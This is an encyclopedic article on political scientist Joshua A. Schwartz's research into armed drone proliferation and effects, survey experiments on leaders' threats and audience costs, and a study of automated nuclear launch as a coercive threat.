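# Joshua A. Schwartz: research on drones, military AI and public opinion

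## Education, academic posts and research questions

Joshua A. Schwartz is an American political scientist who studies how military technology spreads, what the public thinks about using force, and when force or the threat of it works. He works in Pittsburgh at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology, where his title is assistant professor of international relations and emerging technology. His research on armed drones bears on military AI, as does his 2026 study with Michael C. Horowitz of what a state might gain by letting a computer control the launch of its nuclear weapons and then threatening its rivals.

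Schwartz's drone research is less about AI than it may seem. An armed drone doesn't need AI, since a human can fly it remotely, and a count of the countries that own drones shows little about how much the software decides. But the two subjects are converging. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect states to buy millions of drones, too many to manage well without AI. They accept more autonomy in drones, with safeguards, partly because it makes the aircraft harder to disable electronically, but they reject it for nuclear launch, where a single error could do far more damage.

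### Career

Schwartz graduated summa cum laude from George Washington University in 2016 with a BA in economics and political science. His 2020 curriculum vitae lists the posts he held as a student. He interned for Senator Christopher Coons of Delaware in summer 2013 and again in spring 2014, then worked as a research assistant at the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank. In spring 2016 he interned at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. His first published paper on drones was also about proliferation, the spread of a weapon to states or groups that did not have it.

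Schwartz began doctoral work in political science at the University of Pennsylvania in 2016 and received his PhD in 2022, according to his author biography at Just Security, a website on law and national security. The Belfer Center (2021), a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, reported that he started a fellowship in Grand Strategy, Security, and Statecraft in summer 2021, while still a doctoral candidate. He spent the first year at Harvard and was due to spend 2022–23 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose Security Studies Program runs the fellowship jointly with Harvard. According to the Belfer Center's announcement, *Grand Strategy, Security, and Statecraft Fellowship*, the programme supports research on the basic aims of American foreign policy and is funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. The MIT Security Studies Program listed his interests at the time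 as reputation, gender, weapons of mass destruction, drones and coercion.

Schwartz then joined Carnegie Mellon in 2023. On 25 September, Marcellus (2023) introduced him in *Exciting Arrivals* as one of two new assistant professors. He was already teaching a course on technology, weapons and international conflict, so he had started by then. He had the same full title in August 2026 as in May 2025, when he and Horowitz released *Out of the Loop*, an early version of the nuclear study (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

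The Carnegie Mellon University institute that Schwartz joined was changing its name as he arrived. In a letter of 15 August 2023, *Audrey Kurth Cronin Named Director of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security*, the provost announced that the Institute for Politics and Strategy was now the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security and Technology. "Security" soon became "Strategy". Marcellus used the present name in September, and on 6 December the university revised its news story, *Audrey Kurth Cronin To Lead Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology*, to match. The institute teaches the university's political science and international relations students, and the university also gives it the wider job of studying how to develop, use and govern new technologies in war and peace.

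### Co-authors

Schwartz writes most of his papers with others, and who the co-author is usually gives away the subject.

Horowitz works with Schwartz on drones and nuclear automation. He is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where Schwartz trained, and directs Perry World House, the university's global affairs centre. He has served as US deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He was also director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to the host of *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview.

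Matthew Fuhrmann, a professor at Texas A&M University, worked with Schwartz and Horowitz on the statistical papers about who acquires armed drones and whether drones reduce terrorism. He is also a prominent sceptic about whether nuclear threats work. He and Todd Sechser concluded from statistics and case studies that nuclear blackmail fails because its targets do not believe the threats. In the 2026 study, Schwartz and Horowitz look for an exception to this conclusion.

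Schwartz conducts experiments on public opinion with Christopher W. Blair. In their best-known joint paper, published in *International Organization* in 2020, they examine whether women leaders make more believable threats. They have also worked with Jonathan Chu on opposition to chemical weapons and with Paul Lendway on the use of historical analogies in foreign policy debates.

Schwartz's main papers on drones use data about countries rather than surveys. The surveys in his public opinion research are mostly about leaders, threats and weapons of mass destruction.

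### Three questions and a view about force

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* (2023), an interview of 11 December, Schwartz sorted his research under three questions:

- What determines how military technology spreads around the world? His example was the proliferation of armed drones.
- What determines public opinion on the use of force? Here he pointed to his work on attitudes to chemical and nuclear weapons.
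- When is military force effective? His example was the use of armed drones against terrorism.

Research on drones falls under both the first and third questions. The later nuclear study falls under the second and third because it uses a survey to test whether a threat would work.

Schwartz told Carnegie Mellon University that he grew up in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were the defining foreign policy events of his early life. He regarded the Iraq War in particular as a mistake, and it made him curious about why states sometimes go to war for the wrong reasons.

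Schwartz has come to believe that people overstate the benefits of using force and understate the benefits of backing down. His main argument concerns reputation for resolve, other states' belief that a country will stand firm in a conflict. The traditional assumption is that backing down always damages this reputation, and Schwartz notes that this reasoning helped keep the United States in Vietnam while thousands of its soldiers were dying. He thinks the assumption leaves out war weariness. A long war tires a country's public and its leaders, and other states can see that. They may reasonably infer that a tired country is less likely to stand firm next time, so a country that got out early, or never went in, could look more resolute than one that fought on.

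Schwartz claims this only for certain cases. In March 2026, he announced that the *Journal of Politics* had accepted the paper, nine years after he began it. In September 2025, he argued in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that Ukraine could win without attacking Russia, because weak states have beaten strong invaders by outlasting them.

Schwartz is not sceptical of force in general. In a *Washington Post* article that MIT News summarised, he and Fuhrmann wrote that armed drones "appear to be an effective counterterrorism tool". The nuclear study found that automated threats can give a state some leverage. These findings are compatible with his broader view, since a tool can work and still be less useful than its advocates suppose, but they mean the view has to be argued case by case. The reputation argument also covers only foreign audiences. Schwartz's work with Blair found that the American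 public punishes leaders for backing down from a threat, and punishes women more than men, so a retreat that preserves a country's standing with its rivals could still hurt the leader politically at home.

### Threats and what makes them work

Coercion means using threats to get one's way without fighting. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) divide it into deterrence, which aims to stop a target from acting, and compellence, which aims to make a target change course. Most scholars consider compellence harder. A state that gives in to a compellent threat does so publicly, which embarrasses its leaders. People also tend to be more determined to defend the status quo than to overturn it, and a state that yields may be weaker the next time someone threatens it.

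Two terms need to stay separate. Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the other side will carry out its threat. Effectiveness is how far the threat makes the target willing to back down. A simple model of a rational target shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the chance that the other side will act, *C* the harm it would suffer if that happened, and *V* the value of what it would have to give up. The target should back down when

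*p* × *C* > *V*.

Credibility is *p*. Effectiveness depends on all three terms, so a threat that the target doubts will be carried out can still work if *C* is large enough. Nuclear weapons make *C* enormous, but *p* can fall close to zero if the target has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Carrying out the threat would then be ruinous for the state that made it, and the target knows this.

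Much of the theory of coercion therefore concerns ways to raise *p*. One way is through audience costs, the punishment leaders face at home for making a threat and not following through. A leader who expects this punishment has less reason to bluff, and a foreign government that understands this has more reason to believe the threat. A political scientist interested in whether threats work might therefore survey ordinary voters. The finding about women leaders also matters outside domestic politics, because if voters punish a woman more for backing down, her threats may be more credible. Putting a computer in charge of the launch is a much more drastic way to raise *p*.

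### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary what respondents read. With enough respondents, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and every other trait, including unmeasured ones, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the wording.

Researchers can measure an audience cost with a survey experiment, illustrated here with invented numbers. All respondents read about a foreign crisis. In one version the president stays out of it, and 55% approve of how the president handled the crisis. In another the president threatens to intervene and then does nothing, and 42% approve. The audience cost is the difference, 13 percentage points. Now suppose the researchers also randomly vary whether the president is a man or a woman. If the cost is 13 points for the man and 18 for the woman, the extra penalty for the woman is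 5 points. Estimating this difference between two differences precisely takes far more respondents than a simple comparison of two groups.

Researchers can analyze such data in many ways, and some analyses will show an effect by chance. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers record their hypotheses before they collect the data, so readers can check whether the published result is the one they set out to test. Schwartz and Horowitz preregistered their nuclear experiments.

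Some questions can hardly be studied without an experiment. Schwartz and Horowitz had no past cases to count because no historical record exists of states coercing each other with automated nuclear launch systems. But experiments are less realistic than real crises. Respondents react to a few paragraphs about an imaginary crisis and face no consequences if they choose badly. The scenario can also tell them things a real government would have to work out for itself, such as whether the enemy is bluffing. And a sample of voters may be a poor guide to how a cabinet would decide, which is a good reason to survey politicians when they agree to take part.

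### Cross-national statistics

The drone papers use cross-national statistics, which compare many countries, usually over many years. A typical dataset has one row for each country in each year. One column records the outcome, for instance whether the country had armed drones that year, and other columns record possible explanations, such as its wealth, its system of government or the threats it faced. A regression estimates how the outcome varies with each explanation while holding the others constant.

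These data describe real events, but no one assigned drones to countries at random, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. Good Authority, a political science website, described the study of drones and terrorism as an analysis of terrorism in the 18 countries that use drones. A government may buy drones because terrorism is getting worse, which would make the drones look useless or harmful even if they help. Or it may buy them as part of a larger campaign that includes more police and better intelligence, and the effects of the whole campaign would then be attributed to the drones. Researchers can adjust for the factors they measure. They can also compare each country with itself before and after it acquired drones, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays fixed. Neither method accounts for an unmeasured change that happened at the same time as the drones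 were acquired, and 18 countries is a small sample, no matter how many years of data there are for each.

Schwartz thinks his discipline should accept some of this uncertainty. In the 2023 interview, he said political science was moving towards relatively narrow questions, where researchers can be more confident about cause and effect, and that scholars also need to take on the big questions that matter to policymakers.

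## Statistics and cases on the spread and effects of armed drones

Before 2011, only three countries had armed drones: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Another 18 obtained them from 2011 to 2019, as Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) reported in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Schwartz has tried to explain why drones spread when they did and how they affected the countries that got them. The data in his statistical papers end in 2019 or earlier, while his essays mostly concern the cheaper drones that have since become common on the battlefields of Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar.

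### Who gets armed drones

The most obvious reason for a country to want armed drones is a threat from terrorists or hostile neighbours. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tested this explanation alongside two others, prestige and type of government, using data from 1994 to 2019. They examined separately what leads countries to pursue armed drones and what leads them to obtain them, because a government that wants drones must also be able to build them or find a seller.

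States that faced threats, including terrorism, and states that sought higher status were more likely to pursue armed drones. Type of government made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. Until then, a government without the engineers to build an armed drone had to buy from one of very few suppliers. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which supplier states are supposed to export large armed drones only in exceptional cases. With so few sellers, almost no government could buy one, so being a democracy made little difference. China is outside the MTCR, and its entry most helped the non-democracies that the older suppliers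 were least willing to arm.

A new supplier can open a gap in drone ownership between democracies and non-democracies even if demand for drones doesn't change. Suppose 20 democracies and 20 non-democracies want drones, but the existing suppliers will sell to only one country in each group. If a new supplier then sells to ten more non-democracies, the gap between the groups grows from zero to ten. The real data also show a gap in pursuit, presumably because governments make little effort to get a weapon that nobody will sell them.

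The timing fits this account, but other things also changed around 2011, and a single break in a trend is weak evidence of its cause. Later changes in the market allow a better test. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation*, a survey from early 2025 by a British campaign group, lists 48 states that operate armed medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, the large reusable kind. Of these, 23 first acquired them from Turkey, while China's exports have declined. Turkey seems willing to sell to almost anyone, and the latest operators include Romania, Albania and Italy as well as Rwanda. The United States has also slightly relaxed its export rules, which Horowitz and Schwartz analysed in a *Washington Post* piece listed by Penn Today. If supply explains the gap between democracies and non-democracies, the gap should have shrunk after 2019.

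### Why precision strike spread slowly, then quickly

Drones spread fast once a willing seller appeared, but the wider set of weapons they belong to, which military planners call the reconnaissance strike complex, did not. The complex consists of satellites and aircraft that find a target, platforms such as bombers and submarines that carry weapons towards it, and guided munitions that hit it. Other states did not rush to copy it after the United States used it to rout Iraq's army in 1991, although prominent theories of international politics would have predicted such a rush. In *To compete or strategically retreat?*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2025) try to explain why they did not.

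Horowitz and Schwartz argue that a stronger rival gives a state a reason to arm only up to a point. Matching a moderately capable rival is feasible and worthwhile, but if the rival is far ahead, the money is better spent on something else. A state's own capability should therefore rise and then fall as its rivals get stronger. The researchers tested this with data on eight technologies from 1980 to 2017, including cruise missiles, satellites and submarines. States with moderately capable rivals had over twice the capability of states whose rivals were very weak or very strong.

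This is still a correlation, and some states with overwhelming rivals might have been too poor to compete whatever strategy they chose. But in *Stealth and Scale* (2024), an essay for War on the Rocks, Horowitz and Schwartz quote the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards explaining that his country had turned to asymmetric warfare because of the enemy's technological lead. They also list more mundane barriers to competing, since a state needed several technologies at once, most of them expensive, and highly trained people to make them work together.

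Cheap drones have lowered all of these barriers. Horowitz and Schwartz call the result "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Ukraine, whose income per head ranks about 135th in the world, had the capacity to build four million drones a year by late 2024. Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine. These drones can be worth the money even if only 10 or 20 percent get through, because the missiles that stop them often cost many times more. Horowitz and Schwartz want the United States to buy far more cheap systems while keeping the submarines and stealth aircraft that an enemy can't easily find.

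### What drones can do in battle

Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Schwartz argued that people overstate the advantage drones give to an attacker. In April 2024 Iran sent about 170 drones at Israel, and by Israeli estimates the defenders shot down every one. Schwartz gave three reasons why most current drones are easier to stop than crewed aircraft. They are slow. A Shahed-136 reaches about 115 miles per hour, compared with roughly 1,500 for Iran's old MiG-29 fighters. Most drones also carry few countermeasures and, except for small quadcopters, manoeuvre badly. Finally, an enemy can jam the link to the pilot, which is one reason militaries want drones that can fly themselves.

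But Schwartz thought the failure might have helped Iran politically. The attack showed that Iran was willing to respond after Israel killed two of its commanders, and because it did so little damage, Israel was under less pressure to hit back hard. He cited wargames by the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people with military experience were less likely to escalate over the loss of a drone, since no one dies. He conceded that such a weak attack could have made Iran's later threats less credible. The immediate crisis subsided, but by 2026 the United States and Israel were attacking Iran.

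In July 2025 Schwartz published *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* in *Foreign Affairs* with Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's summary (2025), the article describes recent Ukrainian and Israeli operations as a turning point because cheap, AI-enabled systems did so well against traditional military hardware. An automated digest on the financial site AllMind AI also mentions Ukrainian drones costing as little as $600 that damaged or destroyed Russian strategic bombers, and a call for a "high-low mix" in which expensive aircraft such as the B-2 bomber still carry the heaviest payloads.

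That is close to the recommendation in *Stealth and Scale*, and it need not contradict what Schwartz wrote about Iran's attack. Ukraine launched its drones from inside Russia and Israel smuggled drone parts into Iran, so neither had to fly slow aircraft through hundreds of miles of air defences. The United States has since moved in the direction *Stealth and Scale* recommended. It first used a cheap one-way attack drone called LUCAS in its 2026 strikes on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. American engineers copied LUCAS from the Shahed.

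### Do armed drones reduce terrorism?

Pessimists think drones create terrorists. Strikes that kill or terrify civilians may push some of them towards militant groups, and killing a group's leaders may hand control to younger men with less restraint. Optimists reply that fear of drones makes militants move less, communicate less and trust each other less, and that strikes remove people with rare skills such as bomb-making. Most of the evidence came from American strikes in Pakistan and covered days, weeks or months. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, looked instead at yearly terrorism in all 18 countries that they count as having armed drones between 2001 and 2019. (The *Foreign Affairs* article implies 21, so the two counts presumably use different rules.)

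One of their methods is a regression with two-way fixed effects. In simplified form it is

*attacks*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *g*(*t*) + *b* × *drones*(*i*, *t*) + *controls* + *error*,

where *i* is the country, *t* is the year, and *drones* is 1 if the country has them and 0 if not. The term *a*(*i*) absorbs whatever is constant about a country, and *g*(*t*) absorbs whatever affects all countries in a given year. The coefficient *b* is the estimated effect of drones.

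In an invented example, country A suffers 40 attacks in year 1, gets drones, and suffers 32 in year 2. Country B has no drones and goes from 20 attacks to 16. The country terms account for A always being more violent. The year terms account for the fall of four that B saw without drones, assuming A would have seen it too. A's attacks fell by eight, so the estimate is that drones prevented the other four.

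Schwartz and Fuhrmann's (2022) main estimate in their *Washington Post* article *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* is that armed drones lead to about six fewer terrorist attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, reductions of 35 percent and 75 percent. The figures vary with modelling choices, and Schwartz and Fuhrmann say they are more confident that drones reduce terrorism than they are about the size of the reduction.

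Those percentages imply a fall from roughly 17 attacks and 41 deaths a year to about 11 attacks and 10 deaths. If so, the average attack became much less deadly, which fits the optimists' argument about skilled operatives better than the pessimists' argument about reckless successors. But a few massacres can account for most of a country's death toll, so the 75 percent figure could depend on a few unusually deadly years.

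### How far to trust the estimate

Only 11 of the 18 countries carried out drone strikes during the period, so the effective sample is even smaller than 18. The other seven could have benefited only in other ways, such as surveillance or deterrence.

Schwartz and his co-authors adjust for civil war, type of government, income per head, American counterterrorism aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries, but some governments may still have bought drones in response to terrorism. That could make drones look more effective than they are, since unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones whether or not a government buys drones. China's entry into the market could help with this problem, because it affected when some countries could get drones and had little to do with terrorism in those countries.

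A subtler problem arises because the countries got drones at different times. In the next year of the invented example, B gets drones too. Drones in this example prevent four attacks in a country's first year of using them and twelve in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 32 (has drones) | 24 (has drones) |
| Country B | 20 | 16 | 12 (has drones) |

Between years 2 and 3, B gets drones and its attacks fall by four. The regression compares B with A, which already had drones and whose attacks fell by eight, so drones appear to cause four extra attacks. The regression averages this with the correct estimate from the year before and gives an overall effect of zero, although drones prevented attacks in both countries every year.

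The bias can also make drones look more effective than they are. If drones help at first but blowback builds up later, attacks in A gradually rise again, and B's purchase looks better by comparison than it really was. This is awkward for the study because some pessimists predict such slow blowback. The authors also used methods other than two-way fixed effects. Agreement among the methods is reassuring to the extent that some of them avoid using earlier buyers as the comparison group.

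### The studies of Pakistan

Researchers disagree about the effects of American drone strikes in Pakistan. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, examined the tribal areas near the Afghan border from 2007 to 2011. Drone strikes were associated with fewer terrorist attacks, fewer deaths and fewer attacks on tribal elders. Militants didn't seem to have simply moved elsewhere, because violence also fell slightly in nearby areas. But Johnston and Sarbahi found no basis for claiming an effect beyond the week of the strike, and they had no data to test whether strikes helped militants recruit.

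Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, reached the opposite conclusion about 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016. They worried that the United States timed its strikes in response to terrorism. If it struck because an attack was imminent, for example, the strike would appear to cause the attack. They therefore compared what followed windy and calm days, because drones fly less well in strong wind and the United States carried out fewer strikes on windy days. This comparison isolates the effect of the strikes if wind affects later terrorism only by preventing strikes.

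Using the wind method, Mahmood and Jetter found that drone strikes increased terrorism over the following days and weeks. They attribute 16 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan over the period, and 2,964 deaths, to the strikes. They also found angrier newspaper coverage of the United States, more anti-American protests and more Google searches for terms such as "jihad". An ordinary regression on the same data showed no effect, so the findings depend heavily on the wind method.

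As with the 18-country study, the direction of their estimate is more believable than its size, which is hard to accept as stated. They say each strike caused more than four extra attacks a day for a week. Over 420 strikes, that comes to nearly 12,000 attacks. If those were 16 percent of the total, Pakistan would have suffered more than 70,000 attacks.

These studies measure different things. Schwartz and his co-authors count terrorism in the countries that own drones, so a revenge attack in Karachi after an American strike in Pakistan does not count against the American drone programme in their data. Drones could therefore make their owner safer and the country they strike more dangerous, in which case both results would be right. The 18-country study is more directly relevant where a government uses drones against insurgents at home, as Nigeria has against Boko Haram, because the owner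 and the target are the same country.

In the journal abstract, the authors say drones can be effective "in some cases". In the *Washington Post*, Schwartz and Fuhrmann go further, saying their findings strengthen the case that the benefits exceed the costs. Their estimates cover only part of that calculation because they exclude terrorism in other countries and the civilians that drone strikes kill.

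### Do drones make civil wars worse?

Schwartz is much more pessimistic about drones in civil wars. In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, a 2025 essay for the website Lawfare, he and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues John Chin and Haleigh Bartos first describe how quickly drones have spread beyond rich states. Forty states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and the number of non-state groups that launched a drone attack rose from six to 91. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that this spread harms countries in three ways.

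The first is that drones make rebellion easier to start. A commercial drone costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs millions, so a group that couldn't afford an air force can now have a small one. In Myanmar, rebels have built drones in a cave with a 3-D printer and parts from Chinese commercial models. Governments can also use drones to stop rebellions, and the essay cites China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as an example.

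Drones also tempt foreign governments to get involved in wars, because they cost less than most weapons and don't put those governments' pilots at risk. Iran and Egypt supplied drones to Sudan's army, while the United Arab Emirates supplied them to the army's opponents, despite a UN arms embargo. Rwandan drone strikes helped the M23 rebels capture the Congolese cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, after an earlier M23 rebellion without air support had failed.

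Finally, drones may make wars last longer. Constant surveillance from the air makes surprise attacks difficult, and troops who advance in the open are easy targets. Foreign help also tends to prolong civil wars. But Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to destroy about $1 billion of Armenian equipment in a short and decisive war, and Schwartz and colleagues think drones can bring quick victories when the other side lacks drones, good air defences or sound defensive tactics.

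The evidence for these claims consists of mechanisms and cases, with no comparison of civil wars with and without drones. Drones could be common in long wars partly because long wars give everyone time to acquire them. The main example of stalemate, Ukraine, is not a civil war. M23's advance fits the argument about foreign intervention, but its rapid capture of cities is poor evidence for stalemate. The claim that drones attract foreign intervention seems the best supported of the three. The claim that they cause more civil wars to break out has the least support, since most of the examples are of groups already fighting.

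The essay doesn't directly contradict the terrorism study. The study covers a period when few armed groups had drones, so it mostly measures the effect of drones when the government has them and its enemies do not. That advantage has since shrunk. Both could also be right because the terrorism study adjusts for periods of civil war. If drones prolong a civil war and the war brings more terrorism, the estimate excludes that harm. The figure of six fewer attacks a year may therefore miss one of the main ways Schwartz now thinks drones do damage.

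### A treaty on the drone trade

Schwartz and colleagues want a treaty that includes all the major exporters and limits drone transfers to anyone fighting in a country at civil war. Some lawyers think the Arms Trade Treaty already covers drones implicitly, but Schwartz and colleagues want explicit language. They would start with commercial drones, which armed groups often convert into weapons, and are somewhat encouraged by China's decision in 2024 to tighten its export controls. They also argue that common rules would suit the United States, which now accepts limits under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) that China does not. They expect the negotiations to take years.

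In *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a review of 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found no binding agreement dedicated to armed drones and said that export controls lagged behind the technology.

Schwartz's work on proliferation shows why every exporter would have to sign a treaty on armed drones for it to work. American restraint did not stop non-democracies from getting armed drones once China was willing to sell them, and Turkey has since taken over much of China's business. Even a treaty that bound the United States, China and Turkey would do little about the rebels in Myanmar, who need only commercial parts, a 3D printer and advice from online chat rooms to build drones.

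## Survey experiments on leaders, threats and the use of force

Most of Schwartz's survey experiments test how people judge a leader who makes a threat, backs down or uses force. Neither the surveys listed in his November 2020 curriculum vitae nor his known later ones cover attitudes to armed drones or autonomous weapons.

### Women leaders and the price of backing down

Political scientists describe audience costs, the penalties voters impose on leaders who back down from a threat, as tying a leader's hands. Schwartz and Blair (2020), in *Do Women Make More Credible Threats?*, tested whether voters punish women more than men for backing down. Respondents read about leaders in an international military crisis, some of whom made a threat and then backed down. The researchers varied whether the leader and the foreign opponent were men or women.

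Their main measure is the inconsistency cost, which is one part of an audience cost. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger had split audience costs in two in 2016. Let *A* be a leader's approval after each course of action. Then

*A*(stay out) − *A*(back down) = [*A*(stay out) − *A*(follow through)] + [*A*(follow through) − *A*(back down)].

The first bracket is the approval a leader loses by making a threat and fighting instead of staying out. The second is the inconsistency cost. Suppose that 55% of voters approve of a leader who stays out, 50% of one who threatens and fights, and 40% of one who threatens and backs down. The audience cost is 15 points, but only the 10-point inconsistency cost gives the leader a reason to carry out the threat, because a leader who has made it can only fight or back down.

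Schwartz and Blair found that women, and men whose opponent was a woman, incurred a larger inconsistency cost than men facing other men. Their explanation is that a woman who backs down confirms a stereotype that women are weak, which gives women leaders a reason to act tough in a crisis.

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Diplomatic Double Standards*, Americans' disapproval is 20 percentage points higher when a woman makes a threat and backs down than when a man does the same. Some of that gap could come from people who would dislike a woman president whatever she did. The inconsistency cost removes this baseline by comparing each leader with a leader of the same sex who followed through. Unless the scenario named the president's party, it's harder to rule out that some respondents assumed a woman president was a Democrat and reacted to the party.

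The effect on foreign governments is inferred from voters' responses. A woman's threats gain credibility only if the adversary knows that voters would punish her more harshly than a man for backing down. But the adversary may believe the stereotype too. If so, her threat starts out less credible, and the extra punishment at home may only offset that disadvantage. The prospect of that punishment also makes it harder for her to de-escalate.

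Women leaders may also face a penalty for seeking peace. Blair and Schwartz (2021), in *The Gendered Peace Premium*, examined the saying that "only Nixon could go to China", meaning that hawks can make peace more easily because nobody thinks they are soft. In their survey experiments, people saw a woman who proposed peace as conforming to a gender stereotype, and they penalized her for it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, people who disliked a woman's conciliatory approach still regarded her as effective if it produced a peaceful resolution.

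### The madman strategy

Fear of voters can do little to make a threat credible if carrying it out would be ruinous, as with a nuclear attack on another nuclear power. The strategists Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling argued that the target may believe such a threat anyway if the leader seems irrational. Richard Nixon hoped this would work on North Vietnam. During trade talks in 2017, Donald Trump reportedly told an official to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute".

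In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), Schwartz ran five survey experiments and found that being seen as mad gives leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. He considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research found, though the domestic disadvantages may cancel the benefit.

Schwartz applied the argument to tariffs in *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, a May 2025 essay in Responsible Statecraft. He argues that voters want competent leaders, so they disapprove of one who seems mad. Foreign governments notice this and doubt that the leader has enough political support to keep the policy going. Schwartz points out that Trump paused his tariffs for 90 days before reaching any deal, after the public and business reacted badly. But people may simply have objected to higher prices, which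 Schwartz also mentions, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of seeming mad.

Domestic disapproval strengthens a woman leader's threats in the gender study but weakens a madman's threats, because voters punish different things in the two cases. If voters punish backing down, the leader has a reason to follow through. But if they dislike the threat itself, or think the leader is unfit, the leader also loses support by following through.

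Historical data offer less support for the strategy. In *Crazy like a Fox?*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure which leaders had reputations for madness. She found that such a reputation harms general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis starts. That is compatible with Schwartz's result, since an adversary could give way to a frightening leader during a crisis and still challenge him more often. An experiment can simply describe a leader as mad, but sceptics writing in Lawfare argue that real leaders struggle to persuade anyone that they are truly mad, because reputations form early and the act has to be consistent.

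### When retreat protects a reputation

Schwartz's (2026) *Journal of Politics* paper on war weariness challenges the traditional view of reputation for resolve. According to that view, as described in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, observers judge resolve partly by past behaviour, so a country that makes great sacrifices to stand firm is much more likely to look resolved than one that backs down. A state might fight to protect this reputation and so deter other adversaries, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, which describes research the foundation funded.

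Schwartz can accept that observers look at the past. He disagrees about what they infer from a long war. Let *s* be the reputation a state gains by fighting instead of backing down, and *w*(*t*) the reputation it loses because its people and leaders are tired after *t* years. Fighting improves the state's reputation only while

*s* > *w*(*t*).

In his dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), Schwartz concluded that the harm from weariness can equal or outweigh the benefits of not backing down. Even equal harm would count against the traditional view, because a state that fought for its reputation would have gained nothing. If weariness grows with time, the benefits could outweigh the harm in a short war but not in a long one.

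The argument is plausible but hard to act on, because a government choosing whether to fight doesn't know how long the war will last. Weariness also fades, while other states may remember for decades that a country fought, so the balance between the two depends partly on how soon the next challenge comes. A public tired of a distant war might still fight hard to defend its own territory.

In December 2025, Schwartz, Blair and Paul Lendway published an article on whether historical analogies are effective rhetoric in foreign policy debates. As an example, Schwartz cited the accusation that Trump's peace plan for Russia and Ukraine resembles appeasing Hitler.

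### Hidden support for chemical weapons

People may not admit, even in an anonymous online survey, that they would support using chemical weapons. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, used list experiments to avoid this problem. In a typical design, half the respondents see four unrelated statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those four statements plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 17% agree when asked directly, about 13% are hiding their view.

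In three such experiments, Blair and colleagues found that 10% to 17% of Americans misreport their view of chemical weapons use when asked directly. They call these people insincere norm-holders. In a commentary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they warn that a secret ballot lets them vote for a president who favours chemical weapons, and that a security shock could erode the norm as the attacks of 11 September 2001 eroded the norm against torture.

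They found no similar concealment about nuclear weapons, which makes surveys on nuclear use easier to trust. A less comforting reading is that Americans feel less need to hide support for nuclear strikes because they expect less disapproval.

### Whose nuclear strike?

American officials have long worried that using nuclear weapons would alienate allies. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that using them over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, Schwartz (2024) tested whether the public's view of a nuclear strike depends on which country carries it out. He ran three experiments on Americans and one on Indians in 2021.

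In one scenario, a nuclear strike destroys an Islamic State atomic weapons lab and unintentionally kills 1,000 civilians. In the other, a country considers a strike that would deliberately kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to force Iran's surrender and end a ground war. Three of the experiments gave these approval rates:

| Respondents and target | Own country | Ally or partner | Other country |
|---|---|---|---|
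| Americans, Islamic State lab | 53.8% | France: 54.3% | Russia: about 40%; Pakistan: about 44% |
| Americans, Iranian city | 53.7% | Israel: 48.9% | Not included |
| Indians, Islamic State lab | 55.7% | United States: 54.5% | Pakistan: significantly lower |

Schwartz preregistered the prediction that people would approve less of an ally's strike than of their own country's, but he reports no significant difference. He argues that people count allies as part of their own group and regard violence that protects the group as moral. He adopted this version of the hypothesis after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

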